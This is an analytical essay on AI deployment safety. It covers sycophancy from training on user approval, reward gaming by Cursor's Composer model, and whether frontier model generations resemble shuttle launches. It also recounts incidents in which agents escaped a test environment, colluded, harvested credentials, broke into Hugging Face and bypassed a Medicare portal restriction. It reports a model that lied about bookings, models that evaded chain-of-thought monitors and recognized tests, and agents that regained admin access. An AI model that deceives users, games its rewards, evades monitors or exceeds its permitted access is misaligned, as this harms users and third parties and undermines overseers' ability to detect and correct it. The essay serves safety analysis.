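Someone who favours frequent releases can point to how quickly OpenAI recovered. It recognized the problem about three days after the rollout began, reduced the harm that night and restored the old model two days later. It then promised new tests. OpenAI concluded that it can't predict every problem and that real-world use helps it find the subtle ones. NASA, by contrast, knew about its eroding O-rings for more than four years before Challenger.

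A critic can reply that feedback helped create the problem OpenAI then had to fix. The company had a warning before the launch but set it aside because users seemed happy. Before fixing the problem, it exposed a very large number of people to bad advice, and some of them may have acted on it.

Both accounts are partly right. Feedback seems to have done harm before the launch, when OpenAI used ratings to train the model and to decide whether to release it. It helped after the launch, when people described what was wrong and staff investigated. Faster releases might help with this kind of correction, but they would also give a company more chances to train on misleading approval.

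### Why the alarm worked, and when it might not

VentureBeat (2025) reports that users posted screenshots of the flattering answers on Reddit and X. When one user proposed a joke business selling excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised his clarity and self-trust.

Both users knew they didn't deserve the praise. Someone who sincerely believed in a bad business plan might have given the same kind of answer a thumbs-up.

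An alarm can also work when most users are satisfied, because it needs only a few complaints. Suppose 1,000 people receive a flattering answer, 900 like it and 20 find it disturbing enough to report. The 900 would outweigh the 20 in an average rating, but 20 detailed reports give an investigator plenty to work with, if somebody reads them. Reading them may not be enough, though, as Anthropic found in 2025 when users' complaints seemed to contradict each other.

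The sycophancy in the GPT-4o update was also unusually easy to notice. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced AI, said people were talking about it because the model was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected later systems to flatter people more skilfully.

Some research supports his worry. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examines a form that would be especially hard to notice, in which a chatbot gives more reasons for what the user already wants to do than against it. Every reason could be true, and the user couldn't easily tell what the chatbot had left out. The researchers also had another AI model rate the conversations for flattery and agreement. Across 30 decision tasks, the chatbot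 was sycophantic on average by both measures, even when it wasn't instructed to be more sycophantic.

If a company made its model slightly more agreeable in each of ten updates, there might never be a time when thousands of users noticed at once. User complaints are therefore least effective at catching gradual drift.

### Do people prefer the answers that harm them?

Ratings would be a safe target if people consistently gave low scores to harmful answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. The affirming version endorsed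 people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

People who talked to the affirming version were 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again. In the other two experiments, people imagined being in a conflict, read one reply and then wrote to the other person. Of those who read a disapproving reply, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who read an affirming one.

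The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. The participants may have disliked criticism more than they liked flattery. The distinction matters little for a company that trains on ratings, because either preference would push the model towards agreement.

The experiments measured what people intended after a single reply or conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for three weeks. Those who used a sycophantic AI found dealing with other people harder and less rewarding, but their emotional well-being was no different from that of people who used a neutral or challenging AI. Letting people choose among the three kinds did not reduce their preference for the sycophantic one.

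That last result suggests a problem with one of OpenAI's responses to the GPT-4o case, which was to let users choose from several default personalities. Choice would help people who dislike flattery, but those most at risk from flattery may choose a personality that flatters them.

### What users' ratings of Claude show

Experiments can't show how people rate the answers they get in ordinary life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, so they could study data that outsiders can't see. The team used an automated system to look for conversations that might lead users to believe something false, hand over their moral judgements or let Claude make personal decisions for them.

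The most common kind of severe case, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample. Claude most often caused this risk by validating what users already believed, and rarely by inventing something outright.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was more complicated where the harm seemed to have actually happened:

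- Users who had apparently adopted a false belief gave higher ratings than average.
- Users who had apparently acted against their own values on Claude's advice gave much lower ratings than average. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and regretted it.

The simplest explanation is that people rate a harmful answer poorly once they recognize the harm. Someone who has adopted a conspiracy theory feels well informed, unlike someone who regrets a message and knows that something went wrong. But part of the second result is true almost by definition, because the automated system identified those conversations by expressions of regret. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

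Harmful conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase was spread over several months. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started rating conversations.

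If Anthropic still has the older models, it could test them and the newer models on the same set of old messages. If the newer models gave worse answers, that would mean the models had changed. Similar answers would suggest that most of the change came from the users.

Anthropic uses preference models, as other developers do, rather than training directly on raw approval alone. These models learn from human judgements to predict which of several answers is better. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 difficult conversations with the help of AI, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Its choices were about as likely to encourage harmful dependence as answers picked without it, so it neither corrected the problem nor made it much worse, as users' ratings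 alone might have.

### What happens when researchers train on approval

The most alarming evidence comes from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe and had it talk to users simulated by other AI models, which gave it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They then trained it to give more of the answers that got a thumbs-up, and repeated the process.

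In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and gave low ratings when the model admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that it had made the booking. In another setting, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, because they gave high ratings when it did.

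Williams and colleagues had unrealistically assumed that all users would reward harmful answers. They therefore repeated the drug and theft conversations with only 2 percent of users doing so. The model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

A company could easily miss this. The 2 percent are happy with their answers, so the average rating stays high. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also showed no difference from the original model. Reading conversations would work better. A reviewer who read 150 randomly chosen conversations of this kind would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one with a vulnerable user, whatever rating that user had given.

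The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning bad weather.

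Training on approval can produce these results, but they may not be typical. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and they designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The models were also much weaker than current ones. But the researchers' argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, and the ratings of Claude suggest that some do.

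### A weaker result from simulated markets

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts for a less obviously corrupt audience. The audience was twenty simulated people with different personalities, who chose the message they preferred from each pair. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages, and in one version of the experiment also on the audience's comments. Another AI model checked the messages for dishonesty.

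The table gives results for the version that included comments. An untrained model competing against itself would win 50 percent of the time.

| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | Dishonest messages, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% and 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% and 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% and 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% and 7.2% |
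| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% and 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% and 4.8% |

El and Zou conclude that competing for approval makes models less honest. They also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. The gains in popularity therefore don't seem to depend entirely on the simulated audience.

The evidence for increased dishonesty is weaker than the paper's percentages suggest. The paper tested each model on 1,024 products, candidates or news articles. If it checked one message for each, Llama's increase in dishonesty on the sales task amounts to about three extra dishonest pitches, which could easily be chance. Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 dishonest posts to 49, is much more convincing. But Llama became more honest on the same task while becoming more popular.

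Qwen's sales pitches also became slightly less honest with almost no gain in popularity. If that change is real, the audience's preferences may not explain it, since extra training can affect a model in other ways. Training on approval seems risky, but the effect probably depends on the model, the task and whether the audience can tell when a message is false.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Programmers can often tell when an answer is wrong, because bad code fails. This makes Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, a useful test of the optimistic view that user feedback corrects drift. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains its Composer model on its customers' behaviour using reinforcement learning (RL), which is training with reward signals. Daily Dose of DS, a data science website, dates their account to March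 2026.

1. Cursor puts a version of Composer into use and collects data on how programmers respond.
2. It turns their responses into reward signals and adjusts the model.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing has become much worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several new versions in a day.

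Jackson and colleagues report modest improvements in an A/B test, where programmers kept 2.28 percent more of the model's edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. But the model also learned two ways to get better scores without doing better work.

Cursor's model Composer often has to issue commands, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by deliberately issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

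Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is sensible when a request is unclear, but Cursor's reward gave the model no reason to stop asking. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch than they would be in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. They say each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This is a reasonable defence of their method, but it depends on somebody noticing the attempts. Cursor caught the excessive questions by monitoring how often the model edited code. The reward signal had caused the problem and would have made it worse if Cursor had left it unchanged.

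OpenAI lacked a comparable measure in April 2025. It judged the GPT-4o update partly by the same kind of rating it had used in training. A company that trains on feedback needs at least one measure for detecting problems that it doesn't optimize in training.

Training on users' behaviour can also make a model less intrusive. Cursor had earlier trained Tab, a model that suggests code as programmers type, on whether they accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old version, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before.

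Whether someone keeps a piece of code is probably better evidence than a thumbs-up, because it depends on what the person does and not only on how the answer makes them feel. But Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, and a programmer may keep code with a security flaw that nobody discovers for a month. By then, Cursor could have released more than 140 newer versions. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become slower but more informative as the model takes on longer tasks and people judge the finished work.

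### How to measure flattery without rewarding stubbornness

Besides adding tests for sycophancy, OpenAI promised after the rollback to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, said the company was building more precise measures of sycophancy. She also said an earlier effort to reduce false statements had gone too far, and the models began to hedge compulsively and became less clear, VentureBeat reports.

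The same could happen with flattery. A model that never changes its answers won't give in to mistaken users, but it will also reject valid corrections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found this trade-off in leading commercial models and open ones. Simple methods that made the models defer less to users also made them less likely to accept information from other sources. The two effects had a correlation of 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

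Suppose a company tests two models with 100 mistaken objections and 100 correct ones:

| | Gives in to a mistaken objection | Accepts a correct objection | Handles correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable model | 40 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 150 of 200 |
| Stubborn model | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 140 of 200 |

If the company published only the first column, the stubborn model would look four times better, even though it handles fewer objections correctly.

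A test therefore needs to establish whether the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) introduces SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 test messages that labels each user's claim as invalid, contested or impossible to verify. Every model gets the same messages in the same context, so a company could use the set to compare a new version with one from a year earlier.

Moral questions are harder because there may be no agreed answer. One solution is to present the same conflict twice, once from each side. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study that did this with 11 models. In 48 percent of cases, the models sided with whichever person was asking. The two people can't both be entirely right, so the inconsistency is evidence of sycophancy even if nobody knows who was at fault. The study also found that human preference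 data used to train models rewarded this behaviour.

OpenAI was still working on the problem in October 2026, when its update to GPT-6 Luna made answers less flattering but increased factual errors. A company that reported only the reduction in flattery would hide the additional errors.

### How to find out whether ratings help

OpenAI has promised to consider long-term satisfaction. This is better than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it may not be enough, because someone who has adopted a false belief may remain satisfied for years. To find out whether feedback corrects drift or causes it, a company would have to compare people's immediate ratings with what later happened to those people.

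A developer could test whether user feedback corrects drift or causes it by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether they learn from users' ratings. It would randomly assign each volunteer to one version and record their ratings of its answers that day. A month later, it would ask whether they had followed the advice, how it had turned out and whether they would still give the same rating. Independent reviewers would check the answers' factual claims without knowing which version had produced them.

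If training on ratings corrects mistakes, a version trained on them should do better than one that wasn't, both immediately and a month later. If the training causes harmful drift, that version should get higher ratings at first but worse results later. Suppose 10 percent of people regret following one version's advice and 12 percent regret following the other's. The company would need about 3,900 replies per version to detect that difference reliably, according to the sample-size formula for A/B tests. If one person in ten replied, it would have to contact 39,000 people per version, and those who replied might not be typical.

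The company should decide beforehand which outcomes matter. In the three-week experiment with sycophantic AI, a survey of mood alone would have found nothing wrong, even though people's relationships had become less satisfying.

The same study could test how well user feedback reveals these harms. The company could count how many of the people who later regretted an answer had complained or given it a thumbs-down at the time. If most had, better monitoring of complaints might be enough, but if few had, the company would need another way to find such harms.

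A company that updates its model every two or three months could run the month-long study before some of its releases. Cursor couldn't do this for each version it releases, because a new one comes out every five hours, but it could test the training method by keeping one group of customers on a version that doesn't learn from their behaviour.

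## Are new model generations closer to shuttle launches than to software updates?

Cursor can release several versions of its model in a day partly because each one differs only slightly from the last. A new model generation (a more capable model, released under a new name or number after a large training effort) may differ much more. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on each system being similar enough to the next to provide useful lessons. If a new generation differs from the last in ways that matter for safety, a hundred successful updates to the old model are poor evidence that the new one is safe, and the company's relevant experience would be limited to the handful of generations it has launched.

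### Counting the launches

If David Robinson's 12 launch reports span his whole three and a half years at OpenAI, the company averaged about 3.4 frontier launches a year, fewer than the shuttle's four and a half flights. Yet The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* relays his complaint that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Even a pace that is too fast for the staff who prepare launches can produce too few of them to provide much evidence.

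OpenAI has also sped up, releasing a numbered version roughly every two months after GPT-5, but its safety reports don't clearly separate updates from new generations. In November 2026, *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's list of these reports, showed eight recent entries, four of them addenda or updates. One addendum, to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, covered a newly numbered model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI presumably thought some of its evidence about Astra applied to Terra too.

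Counting every developer's models gives a higher figure. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capability score. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks, whereas GPT-4 had led for 352 days. But Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score, as when GPT-5 Pro (150.5 points) replaced GPT-5 (150.0). The count can also miss models that few people are allowed to use, such as an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is in Epoch AI's data without a score.

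By this measure, progress looks gradual. The top score rose by 11.3 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, and no new leader raised it by more than about 3.4 points.

Still, a company learns about moving to a new generation only when it moves to one. Millions of conversations with the same model, though they test that model many times, amount to one test of the move. If every launch carries the same independent risk of disaster, twelve launches of new generations without one would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a risk above about 22 percent per launch. By the same calculation, NASA's 24 safe flights before Challenger ruled out only a risk above about 12 percent.

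### From High to Critical in seven months

An average score can rise smoothly while one ability becomes dangerous. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it judged them below "High" in all three kinds of severe risk it tracked, including cyberattacks. In February 2026 it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. By 7 August it could not rule out that Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

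A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that were not part of it. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands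 on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

The labels may exaggerate the size of the jump, because two models of nearly equal ability can fall on either side of a threshold. OpenAI had also been strengthening its cyber safeguards with every launch since February, so it had something to build on in August. But it evidently didn't think its experience with High models was enough. It delayed parts of Astra's development, encrypted stored copies of the model and began to monitor every use of Astra with tools.

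### Why old evidence may not apply to a new model

A new model's abilities can weaken a safeguard that worked on earlier models. Mowshowitz warned in 2025 that precautions might stop working between one model and the next, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an example. OpenAI looks for misbehaviour partly by having a monitor read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can do this way may be about ten times longer than before. In one of OpenAI's tests, just telling Astra about the monitor could lead it to write much less reasoning, and it occasionally got past a monitor that read only its reasoning.

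Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. Astra also broke fewer security rules than Sol overall. Astra therefore seemed to behave better, but OpenAI was less able to check whether it did.

New uses can make evidence out of date even when the model stays the same. On 29 September, 26 days after Astra's release, OpenAI added to the card an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Such agents will meet situations that rarely come up in a chat. OpenAI similarly warns that its tests on employees' programming tasks are better evidence about internal use than about use by customers.

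A third difficulty is that more capable models are often better at recognizing tests. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days to examine a nearly finished Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra also often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 41 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 51 percent. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

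Companies also tend to build tests from the faults of earlier models, which makes a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, but mostly on different ones. On a test made from the old model's 100 failures, the old model will fail every prompt and the new one perhaps 10, so the new model will seem ten times safer even though both fail equally often. Several of OpenAI's tests for Astra have some of this bias. The company built one around cases that its existing models handled poorly and another from conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI warns that the failure rates in such tests don't represent ordinary use. The rates may also give an unfair comparison between generations.

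OpenAI reduced the problem in some of its tests. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that it had not used to create Astra's training data, and it designed some of its rule-following tests after training Astra ended. These tests are better evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations, although they can still miss a fault that nobody thought to look for.

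### Danger before release

A staged public release can't prevent harm that occurs before it begins. OpenAI says a model like Astra could cause serious cyber harm if malicious people used it or if it took harmful actions that nobody authorized. The second could happen during development as well as after release. OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research systems and read hundreds of its stored credentials.

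NASA's 1977 test with a water-filled motor case put no crew at risk, but a company's test of an AI agent's hacking skills may itself be dangerous.

After the July attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some for Astra, and kept a large training run for later versions on hold until 28 August. It also introduced staged access inside the company, so an Astra model that had passed its checks for staff use went through a period of restricted use before more employees got access.

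These stages resemble a rollout, but training does not. In reinforcement learning, a model takes actions while its weights are still changing, so the company can't approve a finished version before it acts. The company has to rely on isolation and on monitors that can stop the run. If those fail, returning to an older copy of the model won't undo whatever the model has done outside its isolated environment.

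### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that the most important step will allow no second attempt. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he called it the "first critical try", meaning the first time people run an AI that could kill everyone if they had got its goals wrong. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made a similar case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument goes roughly like this:

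1. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting early versions fail and fixing them.
2. If an AI is too weak to overpower people, they can survive its failures and correct it. They can't do this with an AI that is strong enough to stop them.
3. All the practice therefore takes place with systems whose failures people can survive, while the methods have to work the first time on one whose failure they can't.
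4. The difference matters because some problems may appear only in very capable systems. For instance, such a system could behave well while people can still correct it and stop when they no longer can.

By this standard, no shuttle flight was a critical try. Challenger and Columbia killed their crews, but NASA investigated and flew again.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead an alignment team at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people have to get the critical try right, but he thinks Yudkowsky often slides from that claim to a stronger one, that nobody can learn much about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal from weaker systems by ordinary trial and error. He thinks the greater difficulty is institutional, because nothing forces a company to solve the problem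 before it builds a more powerful system.

NASA's history fits Christiano's distinction between learning and acting, because NASA kept flying despite O-ring warnings that its engineers largely understood. But this doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the last step to involve a system that differs from everything people have practised on. The joint that failed on Challenger was the same design that had leaked before.

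Robinson isn't especially worried about extinction, but in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz, he called alignment a science problem rather than an engineering one, because "we don't know how" to do it. If a company doesn't know why a fix worked on one model, it can't be confident that the fix will work on the next.

### What early access to Mythos Preview and Astra revealed

Companies can learn from giving a powerful model to a few users first. In 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 12 vetted partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to TensorFeed, which also reports that the work led to fixes for 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. These figures come from a brief comparison of rival products, so they may not be exact.

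If they are roughly right, early access showed how good the model was at finding flaws in other people's software while those people still had time to fix them. That is a benefit, but early access reveals less about faults in the model itself. If a fault would affect one organization in 20, there is a 54 percent chance that none of 12 partners would encounter it. Anthropic also chose partners it trusted, so their use could show little about what an attacker would try.

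The first organizations to get Astra were in OpenAI's Daybreak cyber defence programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the Daybreak version let approved customers do common defensive tasks, while only certain partners got the most advanced cyber abilities. Because the groups had different limits, good results with one didn't fully apply to another. The wait also annoyed people. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for the staggered rollout and promised broader access soon. A company may therefore feel the most pressure to shorten the early stages of a rollout when launching its most capable model, even though those stages are most needed then.

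Much of what OpenAI has published about Astra's faults comes from tests before the release. OpenAI says its internal use of the model shaped the monitoring it gave to customers. It revised the system card on three dates in September, but the changes it lists concern its own tests and new products, not faults that early customers found. One revision corrected Astra's health scores because OpenAI had set up the original tests wrongly.

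The tests before release give Christiano some support. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took the hardest problems from the same hacking benchmark and planted a tempting target outside each assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attacked these targets in about 55 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it had not built training tasks specifically to pass this test. A failure by weaker models thus gave OpenAI a way to test Astra, a stronger model.

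Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test did not carry over to a fairly similar test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation, so it might behave differently with real targets.

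Neither release was a critical try, since people could learn from both afterwards. They therefore can't show whether the method would work on a system that left no such opportunity. But they give Yudkowsky and Soares some support on a narrower point, that it becomes harder to learn from tests as models improve. Astra recognized tests more often than its predecessors did and revealed less in its reasoning.

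They also support Christiano's worry about institutions. OpenAI wrote that if future generations became harder to monitor at a similar rate, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It released Astra anyway, on the grounds that the model was better behaved. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so it can decide to wait, but nothing outside the company required it to solve the monitoring problem before release.

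### Measuring how well one generation predicts the next

The dispute about ordinary launches depends on how often a new generation has serious faults that nobody could have predicted from the last one. OpenAI has begun to study this. It took 54,218 past programming tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each regenerate it while another AI model simulated the tools. A monitor looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, or 53 percent fewer. Allowing for chance, the true reduction on tasks like these is probably between 30 and 70 percent.

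Astra was flagged less often overall but more often for searching for credentials, so a company that looked only at the total would wrongly expect fewer problems of every kind. When a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

Some of the overall reduction may also come from poorer detection, because OpenAI's monitor judged the models partly by their reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI could check the forecast against Astra's record in real internal work, using reviewers who judge what the model did without relying on its stated intentions. If the forecast was accurate, serious misbehaviour on similar tasks should have fallen by about half, and improper searches for credentials should have become more common.

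A broader test would cover several companies. Before each release, the company would list the specific faults it expected, based on the model already in use. Three months later, outside reviewers would list the serious faults that had appeared, including any from training and internal use, and count how many the company had not predicted. "The model may misbehave" would not count as a prediction, because it could never be wrong. The company would also have to record which expected faults it had fixed before release, so that reviewers did not mistake a successful repair for a bad forecast.

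If surprises made up about the same share of serious faults in new generations as in ordinary updates, it would be reasonable to treat a generation as a large update. If the share were much higher for new generations, the shuttle would be the better comparison. The reviewers would need about 33 serious faults from each group to reliably tell a 10 percent share from a 40 percent one, according to the sample-size formula for A/B tests. One company might take years to collect that many.

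Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly object that even an excellent record would come only from systems whose failures people had survived. The reviewers could partly address this by checking whether surprises were more common after larger jumps in ability. If so, a company should expect its forecasts to be least reliable for the model it is most worried about.

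## What a rollback cannot undo

A company that can't predict a new model's faults can return to an earlier version when they appear, but this doesn't undo what the new model has already done. There may be almost nothing to repair if the model was only giving dull answers, but an agent may have sent a message, deleted a file or submitted a form.

Even trivial harm can be permanent. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government agency that works on cyber security, drew attention to an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put that person back. Rolling back to the previous month's model would not have restored the customer's place. Someone at the gym presumably could have, but only after learning what had happened.

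### Advice and information

Withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update did not help anyone who had already acted on its bad advice. A company can write to the people who received the worst answers, as a carmaker writes to owners during a recall, but by then some of them will have sent an angry message or spent money because of the advice.

Information is also hard to take back. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its results on GitHub, other participants used its method even though the company quickly closed the submission. Leaked passwords are easier to deal with because their owner can replace them if they discover the leak before someone uses them.

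### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI gives most of these dates in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop |
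| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the public internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
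| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected them to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in, or seven from its end, to trace the attack to its own systems. Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI was still asking about the attack as a possible victim of it.

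Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the warnings in May and June as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents the results. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately communicated through an unauthorized channel between 7 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack, and they seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the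 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

All of this happened while OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. Customers weren't using the research model, so OpenAI had no earlier version to return them to. It needed a way to stop the agents and repair the damage they had done.

OpenAI halted the tests on 20 July and had shut down the known work involving the research model's family by 23 July. It then found another copy from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI's 35-second stop command only helps if someone knows a copy is running.

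The agents had also left behind 22 administrator accounts that they had created. OpenAI removed the accounts and began to rebuild part of its computer system. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had already used leftovers from the earlier activity to regain administrator access. Replacing the research model with an older one would therefore not have made OpenAI's systems safe.

At Hugging Face, the agents downloaded four private collections of code and copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face can change its passwords and delete the public copy, but it can't be sure that nobody kept a copy.

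### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, about three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine, also as part of an internal evaluation. When a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, refused it some information, the agent got around the restriction. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

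OpenAI discovered the incident on 11 August, during a review prompted by the larger Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover the incident. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's systems had also failed to detect the intrusion, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would ask why.

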